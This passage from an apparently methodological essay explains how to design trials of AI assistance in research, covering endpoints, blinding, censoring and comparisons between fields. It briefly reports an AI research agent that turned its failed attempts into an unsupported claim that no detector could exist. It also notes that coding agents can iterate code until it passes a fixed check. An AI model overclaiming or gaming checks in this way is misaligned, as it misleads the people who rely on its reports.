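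Grading the papers would improve this design, but not enough to show an effect on quality. Reviewers would have to grade a random sample from each group, because the revised papers in one group are not comparable to those in the other. There was only one extra revision per 200 papers, so even if each extra revision improved a paper by one point on a ten-point scale, the average score in the feedback group would rise by 0.005 points. No realistic number of reviewers could detect that, so an experiment on quality needs an intervention that changes what most participants do.

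#### 150 fields, but no comparison between them

The experimenters stratified the randomization by scientific field, so about half of the papers in each of 150 fields got feedback. Running the same experiment in many fields could help compare AI safety with capabilities research, but this one has too few papers per field for such comparisons. The 31,020 papers average 207 per field, or about 103 in each condition. At the control group's rate, 103 papers would produce about four revisions. If the feedback group in one field had six, the difference could easily be due to chance.

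Wang and colleagues do compare broader groups. Feedback raised revisions by about 20% for papers whose authors all worked in countries where English is not an official language, and had almost no effect on other papers. The pattern was the same for authors with weaker citation records, authors earlier in their careers and papers with fewer references. In each comparison, feedback had a significant effect in the group that probably has less access to feedback and no significant effect in the other. Wang and colleagues suggest that AI feedback helps most where human feedback is scarce. That is plausible, but a significant effect in one group and an insignificant one in another do not establish that the effects differ, which would require testing whether the gap between them is larger than chance would produce.

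The design avoids the refusals that spoiled METR's second trial, because nobody had to give up AI. Authors in the control group could ask any chatbot for comments on their paper. The trial therefore estimates the effect of adding unrequested feedback to whatever help authors already had, and in early 2024 many had little. The estimate also leaves out differences in skill with AI, since every author in the feedback group received comments produced in the same way. Both features are drawbacks for someone who wants to know what AI does for researchers who choose when and how to use it.

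### Randomizing where an idea came from

Two studies by Si, Yang and Hashimoto come closer to AI research than the others. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), 49 specialists in natural language processing each wrote a research proposal, and an AI system built on a language model wrote others on the same topics. All the topics concerned ways of prompting language models, and safety was among them. Reviewers who did not know which proposals were the AI's rated them as more novel than the specialists' (an average of 5.6 out of 10, against 4.8) but slightly less feasible.

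*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), by the same three researchers, tested how well the ideas worked when carried out. They recruited 43 specialists and randomly assigned each an idea from an AI or a human. Each participant spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a four-page paper, which other specialists reviewed without knowing the idea's source. Scores for novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality fell significantly more for the AI's ideas than for the human ones. The AI's ideas lost their initial advantage, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures. With only 43 projects, it is uncertain which ideas were better once carried out, but the larger fall in the AI's scores is good evidence that reviewers had overrated its proposals.

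This is a randomized experiment with a demanding outcome, but it does not estimate the effect of AI assistance. It randomized the source of the idea, and a person did the work in either case. The result therefore doesn't show whether an AI assistant would have made the projects faster or better. It also doesn't show whether AI helps researchers come up with ideas, because the AI wrote its proposals without them. Neither condition represents a researcher who asks a model for twenty ideas, rejects nineteen and reworks the last.

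The same design could answer the question about assistance if it also randomized which participants could use AI while carrying out their idea. The main obstacle would be the amount of work required. The 43 projects took more than 4,300 hours, or over two years of full-time work for one person, and each yielded only one observation. The experiment is still the best model for judging research by its results. Its main lesson for trial designers is that scores for a plan can differ considerably from scores for the finished work.

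### Assessing studies for systematic reviews

In a systematic review, researchers collect all the studies on a question (usually a medical one), judge how reliable each study is, and extract its results. The work suits a trial because it consists of many similar tasks whose answers other experts can check.

Arno, Thomas and colleagues (2022) ran a randomized trial on one of these tasks, reported in *Accuracy and Efficiency of Machine Learning–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessments in "Real-World" Systematic Reviews*. Reviewers judged whether flaws in a study's design could have distorted its results, either with suggestions from RobotReviewer, a machine learning tool, or without them. Their judgements were accurate 89% of the time with the tool and 90% without, close enough to meet the trial's standard for accuracy being no worse with the tool. Assessments took an average of 1.4 minutes less with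 the tool, but the interval ran from 5.2 minutes less to 2.4 minutes more, so it is unclear whether the tool saved time. Only 7 of the 15 review teams that joined completed the trial.

RobotReviewer is much older than today's language models. *AI-Assisted Data Extraction With a Large Language Model* (Gartlehner and colleagues, 2025) is more relevant to current tools, but its comparison was not randomized. The study tested several versions of Claude in six ongoing reviews. Claude extracted the data from each study and a person checked them, while other people extracted the same data without AI. Accuracy was 91% with AI and 89% without, and AI saved a median of 41 minutes per study. Both methods covered the same 63 studies, so the AI-assisted group did not get easier ones. But different people used each method, and without random assignment, part of the time saved could be due to differences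 in their speed. The researchers also found it hard to track time consistently.

These results probably apply more to checking and coding large datasets than to research in general. Some evaluation work is like this, such as reading hundreds of transcripts to judge whether a model refused a harmful request, but deciding what a new evaluation should measure has little in common with it.

### A comparison that only looks like a trial

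*Dr. Claw* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a workspace that organises AI coding agents for research, and includes a study of seven doctoral researchers in AI. The study has several features of a trial but provides very little evidence about cause. It compares Dr. Claw with working without AI and with ordinary chatbots such as ChatGPT, across three stages of research: developing an idea, running an experiment and writing the paper. Each participant contributes data on all three ways of working, blind raters score the output, and the paper reports significance tests. Dr. Claw has the best results for time, quality and experience.

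The comparison is weak because the researchers obtained the times in different ways. The software logged how long participants took with Dr. Claw while they worked on tasks in a common framework. For the other two conditions, participants estimated from memory how long tasks from the previous month had taken. If a researcher remembered four hours of unaided work as six, the time ratio would be 0.67 even if the tool saved her no time. The developers in METR's trial misjudged AI's effect by more than that, even though they had just spent months timing the tasks.

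Tasks were also not randomly assigned to the different ways of working. An AI researcher in 2026 who did a task without any AI in the past month probably had a reason, such as confidential data or a problem the chatbot had already failed to solve. Those tasks may have been slower for reasons unrelated to the tools. Participants also had three weeks to practise with Dr. Claw before the comparison began, and the recorded times for experiments exclude the time models spent running.

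The significance tests do not resolve these problems. For the experiment and writing stages, the comparison of time with and without AI has a p-value of 0.0469, so a difference this consistent would arise by chance less than 5% of the time if the tools made no difference. This is the lowest value the test can produce with seven people and three pairs of conditions to compare. It reflects near-unanimity among the participants, which a shared bias in their memories would also produce. Song and colleagues call the statistics exploratory and list recall bias among the threats to the study.

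The same seven people could have taken part in a small randomized trial if coin flips had determined which tasks they did with Dr. Claw and the same software had logged their time with and without it.

### The paper that MIT disowned

For a few months, *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), a paper by a doctoral student at MIT, seemed to be the most impressive evidence on AI in research. It described a company that gave 1,018 scientists an AI tool for discovering materials, in random order. According to the paper, scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. This would have been a randomized trial across a whole research laboratory, with outcomes much closer to scientific progress than time spent or revisions made.

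In May 2025, after a confidential internal review, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the origin, reliability or validity of the data, or in the truth of the research. It asked arXiv to withdraw the paper. MIT cited student privacy laws and its own policy as reasons for not disclosing the outcome of the review, so it did not explain what was wrong with the data. People still cite the 44% figure in discussions of AI and science, but it provides no usable evidence of how much AI speeds up research.

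## Deciding when an open-ended research task is finished

In its first trial, METR could count a task as finished once the pull request was ready to merge, but research has no such event. A researcher who sets out to learn why a model refuses harmless requests may discover on the second day that a labelling mistake in the test data explains most of the refusals. It is then unclear whether she has finished the task, failed at it or started a different one, and she decides for herself when to stop. If she shows convincingly that a promising method doesn't work, that null result may be a success, since it saves her colleagues from trying the method.

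AI can affect when a researcher decides she is finished. Suppose each experiment takes five hours without AI and three hours with it. Without AI, she runs four experiments and writes up her answer after 20 hours. With AI, she runs seven because each is quicker, and writes up her answer after 21 hours. The time ratio is 1.05, a slight slowdown, even though every experiment took 40% less time and her answer has more evidence behind it. If she instead stops after two experiments because the assistant's summary sounds confident, AI will seem to save far more time than it does.

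The closest equivalent of a merged pull request in research is an accepted paper, but acceptance takes months and depends heavily on luck. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had two committees review the same papers. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected by a second committee. Trial designers therefore have to construct their own endpoint, and any endpoint they construct will leave something out.

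### Passing a fixed check

The simplest approach is to specify an artefact and a test for it before the trial, then stop timing at the first submission that passes. The Copilot experiments with set tasks did this. In research, the artefact might be a script that reproduces a published figure. No one has to judge the work, so a judge's opinion of AI can't influence the result.

Researchers can use instruments to check whether a laboratory task is finished. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that model the steps of producing a virus, using harmless materials. Everyone could search the web, and 77 could also use language models from Anthropic,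 Google and OpenAI. Each task had a numerical pass mark. To pass the cell culture task, for example, participants had to keep human cells growing through three rounds of transfer, with enough of the cells alive each time.

A pass mark can turn out to be wrong. After the participants had finished the virus production task, the team cut its threshold to a fifth of the original value, because it had not given them enough DNA to reach it. The team made this change before it learned who had used AI, so it could not have chosen a threshold to favour one group. It based the new threshold on what its own staff could achieve. It would have been better to have staff attempt every task before the trial.

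The bigger limitation is that a fixed check only works when the designer can say in advance what a correct result looks like, which rules out most questions worth researching. A coding agent that can run the check can also keep changing its code until it passes, and the researcher may then submit code that she doesn't understand and that fails on any other input. Hiding some of the test cases makes this less likely.

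### Scoring the work after a fixed time

Another option is to give everyone the same number of hours and score whatever they have at the end. RE-Bench, the benchmark that includes the kernel task, used this method to compare AI agents with human experts on seven ML engineering problems. Every attempt gets a score, so the analysis doesn't have to account for unfinished tasks, and participants can't appear faster by stopping early.

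A difference in scores doesn't show how much time AI saves. If AI raises the average score after eight hours from 40 points to 60, the extra 20 points might represent one more hour of unaided work or another week, depending on how hard the later points are to get. Scoring the work every hour helps because it shows when each group reaches a given score. If people reach 40 points after five hours with AI and eight hours without it, the time ratio for that level of quality is 0.63.

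The result also depends on how many hours the designer allows. Suppose people with AI reach 40 points within two hours and level off at 45, while people without AI reach 40 points after eight hours and 70 after sixteen. AI would look helpful in an eight-hour trial and harmful in a sixteen-hour one.

RE-Bench is now mainly of historical interest. Among the newer benchmarks that Kirgis and colleagues list, PostTrainBench has agents improve small language models within a fixed time, and MLS-Bench has them devise better machine learning methods and scores these against the work of human experts. Agents have beaten expert humans on some tasks with a fixed metric, such as training a small language model more efficiently. In a trial with such a task, people in the AI-allowed condition could hand the task to an agent and wait, so the score would show little about what AI does for a researcher. The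 designer also has to decide whether participants may stop before time runs out. In PostTrainBench, someone had to tell GPT-5.5 to continue whenever it stopped early.

### Counting milestones

When few people finish, an all-or-nothing endpoint wastes most of the data. Hong and colleagues' primary endpoint was completing all three core tasks (cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production). They had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without, but only four of 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of 76 without it (6.6%) succeeded.

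The trial had too few successes to show whether AI made a difference. People with AI were 0.79 times as likely to succeed as those without it, but the 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the chance of success by three-quarters or more than doubling it. The trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The team had also registered an intermediate milestone for each task. In cell culture, the milestone was one successful round of transfer instead of three. People with AI reached the milestone more often in every task except virus production. In an exploratory analysis, the team split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps and recorded how far each person got.

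| Endpoint | Result |
|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% with AI, 55.3% without (one-sided p = 0.059) |
| Completed the cell culture task, regular attenders only | 79.7% with AI, 62.5% without (one-sided p = 0.025) |
| Completed a typical task, estimated from all five together | 1.42 times as likely with AI (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |
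| Got further through the steps of a task | 81% to 96% probability that AI helped, depending on the task |

The choice of endpoint therefore changed the finding from no detectable difference to what Hong and colleagues call a modest benefit. The benefit is plausible but far from certain, because the interval for a typical task includes no effect and the team decided to pool the tasks only after seeing how few people finished them. The group with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps, but this is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be. Anyone who completes the sixth step of a task has also completed the first five, so a few people who started better could put their group ahead at every later step.

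Milestones can also measure activity instead of progress. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but they asked for the correct materials about as often as people without it. AI would have looked useful if the milestone had been requesting any materials, but not if the materials had to be correct. Each milestone should therefore require some evidence that the work so far is right.

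In a research trial, the ladder might run from reproducing a baseline, through a first valid measurement and a control experiment, to an answer that other experts accept. AI might speed up the early steps, which are mostly programming, but not the last. A trial that counted steps would then show a benefit even if nobody answered a question any sooner. The rules also have to allow credit for a later step without the earlier ones, because someone who finds a shortcut may skip steps that the designer thought necessary.

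### Asking judges whether the question is answered

Experts can judge the answer if no instrument can check it. Before random assignment, the researcher and the experimenter write down the question, the evidence that would settle it and what a negative answer would have to show. When the researcher thinks she is done, she submits a short report to judges who don't know whether she could use AI. The clock stops while they decide whether to accept the report, and starts again if they return it with reasons. The endpoint is the total working time up to the version they accept.

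Having judges review the report is the closest equivalent to a pull request review. The judges can count a null result as a success, and they return the report if the researcher stopped too soon. She can switch to an easier question only if they agree that its answer also answers the original question.

Kirgis and colleagues show how much difference it makes to use acceptance as an endpoint, although they tested AI agents working alone and did not run a randomized trial. They took research questions from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to graphics chips to produce a paper. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing for a conference.

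The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, fixed faults on rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset complete papers. People stepped in only to repair a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. The study's authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They found a few minor results interesting, but complained that the experiments were poorly justified and that the evidence didn't support the conclusions. Both agents succeeded if the endpoint is running experiments and writing a paper, or finding something that interests an expert, but failed if it is getting the paper accepted.

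One of the papers shows why negative answers need their own standard. The agent was asked to design a way to detect when a model's data no longer resemble its training data. When its early attempts failed, it argued that no such detector could exist and reported that as its result. The author who reviewed the paper called this "a huge leap". If a trial accepted any negative answer, participants could finish a task just by reporting that their attempts had failed. A reasonable rule is to accept a negative answer only if the experiments could have detected an effect of a size stated in advance. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that they required a paper and gave the agent no way to report that it had no answer, which may have encouraged it to overclaim. A trial should let participants report that they have no answer and count those tasks as unfinished.

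The study covers only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Either fact about the reviewers could have made them harsher. But the agents' own AI reviewers raised many of the same objections and never recommended acceptance, so bias is unlikely to explain the rejections. The harder problem for a trial designer is that the original authors, though unusually well qualified to judge an answer, need days to review it in depth.

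### Ranking finished work

Judges often find it easier to say which of two reports is better than to decide whether either is good enough. In a blinded ranking, two researchers work on the same question for the same number of hours, one with AI and one without. Judges then see the reports in random order and choose the better one. A strict judge and a lenient judge may well make the same choice, so differences in their standards matter less.

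A ranking shows which report is better but not by how much. If judges prefer the AI-assisted report in 60 of 100 pairs, AI probably helped, but the reports could be slightly better or vastly better. Rankings are therefore a poor basis for comparing fields, since a 60% preference could reflect very different gains in interpretability and in ML engineering. Judges can also pick a winner when both reports are bad. In a ranking of the two papers that Kirgis and colleagues commissioned, the winner would have been a paper that scored 2 out of 6.

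### Keeping judges blind

Judges who know which work involved AI may mark it down because they distrust AI, or up because they expect it to be good. To prevent this, Hong and colleagues had participants label their samples with secret codes and use separate nicknames in the laboratory. Two couriers, who knew who had AI but took no part in the assessment, collected and mixed the two groups' samples so that assessors couldn't use the order of arrival to infer which group a sample came from.

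Unlike a dish of cells, a research report may contain clues that a chatbot was used. Authors who took part in Kirgis and colleagues' study found the agents' prose dense and heavily hedged, so they might have recognized it even if nobody had told them who wrote it. A trial can reduce such clues by having everyone fill in the same short template and by removing chat logs, file dates and code comments. One editor, or one language model with fixed instructions, can then rewrite every report from both conditions in the same style, and the researchers can check that the meaning hasn't changed.

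Rewriting the reports also removes any real improvement in clarity. If the trial should measure clarity, among other things, separate judges can grade the original reports for it. Rewriting can't hide clues in the content, such as an unusually large number of routine extra checks.

To test the blinding, the experimenter can ask judges, after they score each report, to guess whether the researcher had AI assistance. If they are right about half the time, the blinding worked. If they are right 80% of the time, they may have recognized AI assistance from the style, but they may also have guessed it because those reports were better. Another group could guess from the same reports with the results removed, which would show how well people can tell from style alone.

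### Measuring how far judges agree

The share of decisions on which two judges agree can be misleadingly high. The two NeurIPS committees disagreed on about a quarter of the papers, so they agreed on three-quarters. But most papers fail, and two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would both accept 6.25% and both reject 56.25%, agreeing on 62.5% by luck. A common statistic, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

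kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement corrected for chance is (0.75 − 0.625) ÷ 0.375, or about 0.33, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The acceptance rate of a quarter can be derived from the other figures. The committees disagreed on a quarter of the papers, and each committee accepted half of those, or an eighth of all papers. That eighth was half of what each committee accepted, so each accepted a quarter of all papers.

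Using several judges makes scores more reliable. According to Kirgis and colleagues, about half of the variation in NeurIPS review scores was subjective. If the other half reflects the papers themselves, and reviewers err independently, averaging three scores raises the share of variation that reflects the papers to three-quarters.

When blind judges score answers, their disagreements add noise but don't favour either condition. When they accept or reject answers, their mistakes also shrink the measured effect. Suppose 60% of the answers produced with AI are adequate, compared with 40% of those produced without it. If the judges wrongly reject 20% of adequate answers and wrongly accept 20% of inadequate ones, they accept 56% of the answers produced with AI and 44% of those produced without it, so a true difference of 20 percentage points shrinks to 12.

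Judges' errors can distort a comparison between fields. If a program checks the ML engineering tasks without error while judges assess the interpretability tasks, AI will seem to help ML engineering more even when the true benefit is the same. The designer should therefore have at least two judges independently assess a sample of the work in each field, and report how well they agreed.

### Dead ends and time limits

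No trial can wait indefinitely for an answer, so the designer has to cap the time on each task. A task that is still unfinished at the cap is censored, meaning that the experimenter knows only that it would have taken longer. Suppose each condition has ten tasks and a cap of 40 hours:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks finished within 40 hours | 7 | 5 |
| Average time for finished tasks | 20 hours | 18 hours |
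| Average time up to the cap, all tasks | 26 hours | 29 hours |

The time ratio of 1.11, calculated from finished tasks only, may wrongly suggest that AI slows people down. AI may have allowed people to finish two hard tasks that they would otherwise have run out of time on, and those long times raise the average. The same problem could also have affected the first Copilot trial.

The last row avoids the problem by including every task and counting the unfinished ones as 40 hours. With AI, the total is 7 × 20 + 3 × 40 = 260 hours, or 26 per task. Without AI, it is 5 × 18 + 5 × 40 = 290 hours, or 29 per task. The time ratio is 0.90. Statisticians call this average the restricted mean survival time, because they developed it for trials in which the event is often a death. Royston and Parmar (2013), in *Restricted mean survival time*, define it as the average of whichever is smaller, the time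 to the event or the cap:

restricted mean = average of min(*T*, *t*\*)

Some statisticians recommend comparing the restricted mean survival time in the two conditions. This is the average of min(*T*, *t*\*), where *T* is the time the task would take and *t*\* is the cap. They prefer it to the more usual hazard ratio, which in a research trial would compare how quickly unfinished tasks get finished in the two conditions. A single hazard ratio describes the effect well only if the ratio stays the same however long people have been working, and it may not if AI solves the easy tasks within an hour and doesn't help with the rest.

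Researchers have to report the cap with the result, because a different cap would give a different answer. If every unfinished task in the example would have taken 60 hours, the full averages would be 32 hours with AI and 39 without, a time ratio of 0.82, so the 40-hour cap leaves out more than half of the saving. Hong and colleagues used the same measure over the length of their trial and found that people with AI succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner, with no clear difference in time for the other tasks.

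Some trials of AI still compare completion times only among participants who succeeded. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent*, Bono, Cheng and Lozano (2025) tested a Microsoft agent that helps administrators manage who can access a company's systems. On one task, 76% of people with the agent answered correctly, compared with 49% of those without it. Among those who were correct, the average time was 9 minutes with the agent and 17 without. Bono and colleagues sensibly left out wrong answers because people without the agent might give up quickly and so look fast. But those who succeeded without the agent were probably more skilled on average than those who succeeded with it, so the comparison may understate the time saved.

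A trial needs a separate rule for tasks that researchers abandon. If a researcher gives up on a question after six hours, recording six hours would make it look as if she had finished quickly. Treating the task as censored at six hours is not much better, because the usual methods then assume that she would have finished about as quickly as the others still working, whereas people tend to abandon the tasks that are going worst. The simplest rule is to count the task as 40 hours.

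Suppose a researcher's idea won't work, and she can demonstrate this to the judges' satisfaction after 10 hours with AI or 30 hours without it. AI has saved her 20 hours, but the trial will detect the saving only if a well-supported negative answer counts as finishing. Otherwise, the task will be recorded as taking the full 40 hours with or without AI.

### Writing the rules down first

Drug trials face similar problems when patients stop taking a medicine, switch to another or die. *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), published by ICH, an international body that sets common standards for testing medicines, provides a framework for dealing with them. Under this framework, trial designers define in advance the estimand, which is the treatment effect they want to estimate. The definition includes the summary used to compare groups and the handling of intercurrent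 events, which are events after treatment starts that change what a measurement means or make it impossible.

The addendum describes five strategies, and a trial can use different ones for different events. Applied to research tasks, they might look like this:

| Strategy | Example of an event | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | A researcher allowed to use AI doesn't use it | Use her recorded time anyway |
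| Composite | She abandons the question | Make abandonment part of the outcome by counting it as 40 hours |
| Hypothetical | The AI provider has a two-day outage | Estimate the time the task would have taken without the outage |
| While on treatment | She leaves the trial halfway through | Count the milestones she reached before leaving |
| Principal stratum | Some tasks are too hard to finish without AI | Estimate the effect only for tasks that people would finish in either condition |

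The treatment policy strategy corresponds to an intention-to-treat analysis. The principal stratum strategy covers only tasks that would be finished both with and without AI. It is easy to confuse with a comparison of the tasks each group finished, but nobody can observe which of the seven tasks finished with AI would also have been finished without it. ICH warns that comparing the patients in each group who did not have an event is very hard to justify. The same caution applies to the stronger cell culture result among regular attenders in Hong and colleagues' trial, since having AI might affect who keeps attending. About the same share of each group attended regularly, which makes a large bias less likely but doesn't rule it out.

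In this framework, reaching the time cap is a limit on what the experimenter observes, which the analysis has to handle, and not an intercurrent event. If the summary is the average time up to 40 hours, a task still running at 40 hours has all the data the summary needs, but data are missing if the experimenter loses track of an unfinished task before then. Suppose one of the three unfinished tasks in the AI-allowed condition was last observed at 15 hours. Its time up to the cap could be between 15 and 40 hours, so the average for that condition could be between 23.5 and 26 hours. ICH recommends planning such checks in advance to find out how wrong an assumption would have to be to change the conclusion.

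Hong and colleagues used this framework. For their primary endpoint, they counted dropouts as not having completed the tasks. For completion times, they used a hypothetical strategy and treated dropouts as censored, which is more doubtful if people left because their experiments were failing. They registered the full analysis plan after the trial had started but before anyone knew the assignments. By then, they had replaced their planned statistical test with one better suited to small numbers of successes.

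Agreeing on the rules early matters even more when a trial compares two fields. Suppose interpretability and ML engineering both produced the results in the 40-hour example. An analyst who compared only finished tasks in interpretability would report a time ratio of 1.11, while one who used the average time up to the cap in ML engineering would report 0.90. The difference in methods alone would make AI appear to slow down interpretability and speed up ML engineering.

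## Comparing speedups between kinds of research

Once both fields use the same endpoint and the same rules for unfinished tasks, a trial can estimate a time ratio for each. Dividing one ratio by the other compares the fields, but the result is easy to misread because the trial randomizes only whether people use AI on a task, not which field the task belongs to.

### The ratio of time ratios

The target of the comparison is the ratio of time ratios, which is the time ratio in one category of work divided by the time ratio in another. A value of 1 means that AI helps both equally. An invented trial might produce these four averages:

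| | AI disallowed | AI allowed | Time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML engineering | 4 hours | 2 hours | 0.50 |
| Interpretability | 8 hours | 6 hours | 0.75 |

The ratio of time ratios, interpretability over ML engineering, is 0.75 ÷ 0.50 = 1.5. AI makes ML engineering twice as fast and interpretability 1.33 times as fast, so the speedup factor for ML engineering is 1.5 times as large. Dividing the other way round would give 0.67, so researchers have to state which field's time ratio is the numerator when they publish the result.

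A regression gives the same comparison with a confidence interval, and it can also correct for chance differences in the tasks:

log *T* = category baseline + *β* · *AI* + *δ* · (*AI* × *category*) + *γ* · log *F* + person effect + *ε*

Here *category* is 1 for interpretability and 0 for ML engineering. The category baseline allows tasks in one field to take longer than in the other even without AI. *F* is the forecast of how long the task would take without AI, and the person effect allows for researchers who are generally faster or slower than their forecasts. (In METR's regression, *δ* was the coefficient on the forecast. Here *γ* has that role.)

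The product *AI* × *category* is 1 only for interpretability tasks on which AI is allowed, so *δ* is the difference between AI's effect in interpretability and its effect in ML engineering. In the invented trial, *β* is log 0.50, or −0.693, and *β* + *δ* is log 0.75, or −0.288, so *δ* is 0.405 and *e*^*δ* is 1.5. A trial that also covers evaluation work needs a second product term for that category.

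Becker and colleagues used a similar regression to compare familiar with unfamiliar issues. They generally left out person effects, which explained little once the model included the forecasts. If several people do the same task, an effect for each task can largely replace the forecast. One of the models in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) has effects for each participant and each task but no term that combines the AI condition with the task category, so it cannot estimate whether AI saves more time in one category than in another.

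A comparison of fields should also allow for AI helping some people more than others. If ten interpretability researchers do 15 tasks each and three of them are unusually good with AI, the result for the field depends partly on who volunteered. An analysis that assumes AI helps all ten equally treats their 150 tasks as 150 independent pieces of evidence about the field, so its confidence interval will be too narrow.

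The regression can also mislead if AI makes completion times more variable in only one field. In an earlier example, AI shortened one task and lengthened another, which left the average log time unchanged but raised the total time by two-thirds. If AI did this in interpretability and had no effect in ML engineering, the regression would give a ratio of time ratios of 1, while the plain averages would give 1.67. Analysts should report both ratios.

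### Hours saved or share of time saved

Suppose AI cuts an ML engineering task from 2 hours to 1 and an interpretability task from 20 hours to 15. ML engineering has the better time ratio (0.50 against 0.75), but AI saves more time on the interpretability task (5 hours against 1). Comparing hours saved per task favours whichever field has longer tasks. Ten such ML engineering tasks would also take 20 hours without AI, and AI would save 10 of those hours, twice as many as on the interpretability task.

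Whether AI appears to help one field more than another can depend on whether its effect is measured in hours saved or as a ratio of times. In the table of invented averages, AI saves two hours per task in both fields, so a comparison in hours would find that it helps both equally. If AI had instead halved the time for both the 2-hour task and the 20-hour task, the ratios would be equal but the savings would be 1 hour and 10 hours. When tasks take longer in one field than in the other, AI's effect cannot be equal between the fields on both scales unless it has no effect.

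Ratios are better for asking whether safety research keeps pace with capabilities research, because that question is about relative speed. Hours saved are more useful to a manager with a fixed list of tasks who wants to know where AI would free the most staff time. Chan and colleagues recommend reporting each group's performance and the gap between groups. Publishing all four averages lets readers calculate whichever comparison they need.

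### Testing the difference itself

Another invented trial finds a time ratio of 0.70 for ML engineering (95% interval 0.53 to 0.93) and 0.80 for interpretability (95% interval 0.60 to 1.06). Only the first result is statistically significant, but the data don't show that AI fails to speed up interpretability, or even that it speeds up ML engineering more.

Gelman (2005), a statistician, points out that a significant result and a non-significant one may not differ significantly from each other. He had come across the mistake twice in a couple of weeks, in a talk by a leading political scientist and in a psychologist's paper. To avoid it, the analyst has to estimate the difference and its own interval. *Epidemiology of Rounding Error* gives the formula for two independent estimates:

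standard error of the log ratio = √(*SE*₁² + *SE*₂²)

*SE*₁ and *SE*₂ are the standard errors of the two log time ratios. Both are about 0.144 in this example, which gives a combined standard error of 0.204. The ratio of time ratios is 0.80 ÷ 0.70, or 1.14, and its interval runs from 0.77 to 1.70, so the trial can't show which field AI helps more. If the same people work in both fields, the two estimates are not independent, and the standard error of *δ* should come directly from the regression.

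Results that look very different can be compatible. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) considers two identical experiments, one with a p-value of 0.2, which almost everyone would dismiss, and one with 0.005, which most people would consider strong evidence. The first estimate is 1.28 standard errors from zero and the second is 2.81, a gap of 1.53. But the standard error of the difference between them is √2 times as large, so the difference is only 1.08 standard errors from zero. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 28% of the time.

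Merali's 2025 trial with consultants, data analysts and managers tests such differences properly. Merali called a task "agentic" if it required several steps with outside tools, such as making a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. The other tasks mainly involved analysis or writing. The table shows the effect of having any AI model on three outcomes. Base earnings per minute measure speed because each acceptable task paid a fixed $15. Total earnings also include a bonus for quality.

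| Outcome | Effect on non-agentic tasks | Effect on agentic tasks | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base earnings per minute | +$0.83 (p < 0.001) | +$0.18 (p = 0.48) | 0.050 |
| Grade, on a seven-point scale | +0.82 (p < 0.001) | +0.27 (p = 0.31) | 0.11 |
| Total earnings per minute | +$1.58 (p < 0.001) | +$0.34 (p = 0.46) | 0.043 |

In all three rows, one effect is highly significant and the other is not significant, but the evidence that the two differ is borderline for both measures of earnings and weakest for grades, where chance could fairly easily explain the gap. The comparison rests on only three set tasks per profession, and participants used a plain chat interface that may have limited AI's usefulness on the agentic tasks. The earnings effects are measured in dollars per minute, so the same percentage gain would add more dollars on tasks that people already finished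 quickly without AI.

Counting significant results has the same weakness. *The efficiency-gain illusion* reports that AI significantly reduced mental effort on 17 of 24 tasks, but this doesn't show that AI helped less on the other seven. Similarly, Wang and colleagues report a p-value below 0.05 for authors earlier in their careers and 0.28 for the rest, which doesn't show that the effect differed between the two groups.

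A non-significant difference is also not evidence that AI helps both groups equally. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a preregistered trial in which AI cut completion times for both more and less educated participants, with no significant difference between the two effects. Only a narrow confidence interval around that difference could show that the effects were nearly equal. AI also increased the chance of finding the root cause of the assigned problem more for the less educated participants, so a trial that recorded only time would have missed one way in which AI narrowed the gap between the groups.

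### A comparison of tasks in METR's later data

TFD's reanalysis of METR's late-2025 data shows how this kind of regression works on real tasks, and how much the result depends on how the analyst defines the categories. TFD separated tasks on which developers had forecast, before randomization, that AI would save at least 60 minutes from the rest. The regression included the product of that category and the AI condition. It gave a speedup of 12% on tasks with large forecast savings and 5% on the others. If these are reductions in time, the ratio of time ratios is 0.88 ÷ 0.95, or 0.93.

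The direction is plausible, since developers in METR's first trial also had some sense of which tasks AI would help with most. But TFD gives no confidence intervals, and the difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the data. METR's interval for the 47 new developers runs from 15% less time to 9% more, and a difference between two parts of a sample is usually less certain than the average over the whole sample.

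TFD also chose the 60-minute threshold after looking at the results. It first used the forecast saving in minutes instead of two categories, but this gave odd results. TFD then found that thresholds set at larger savings tended to produce larger differences, and deliberately chose one that favored a larger difference to explore how much METR might have missed. This is reasonable for exploration, and TFD describes it openly, but it means the gap between 12% and 5% probably overstates the true difference.

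The threshold also mixes expected benefit with task length, because nobody can expect to save an hour on a 45-minute task. A forecast saving of 5% on a 20-hour task counts as large, while a forecast saving of 80% on a one-hour task does not. Becker and colleagues avoided this in the first trial by grouping issues according to the percentage of time developers expected to save.

The data also exclude the tasks that developers withheld. TFD tried a rough correction, which raised the estimated speedup to 20%. It assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing, and that the speedup for those missing was about as large as the largest effects in the data. TFD acknowledges that no such calculation can truly correct for missing work.

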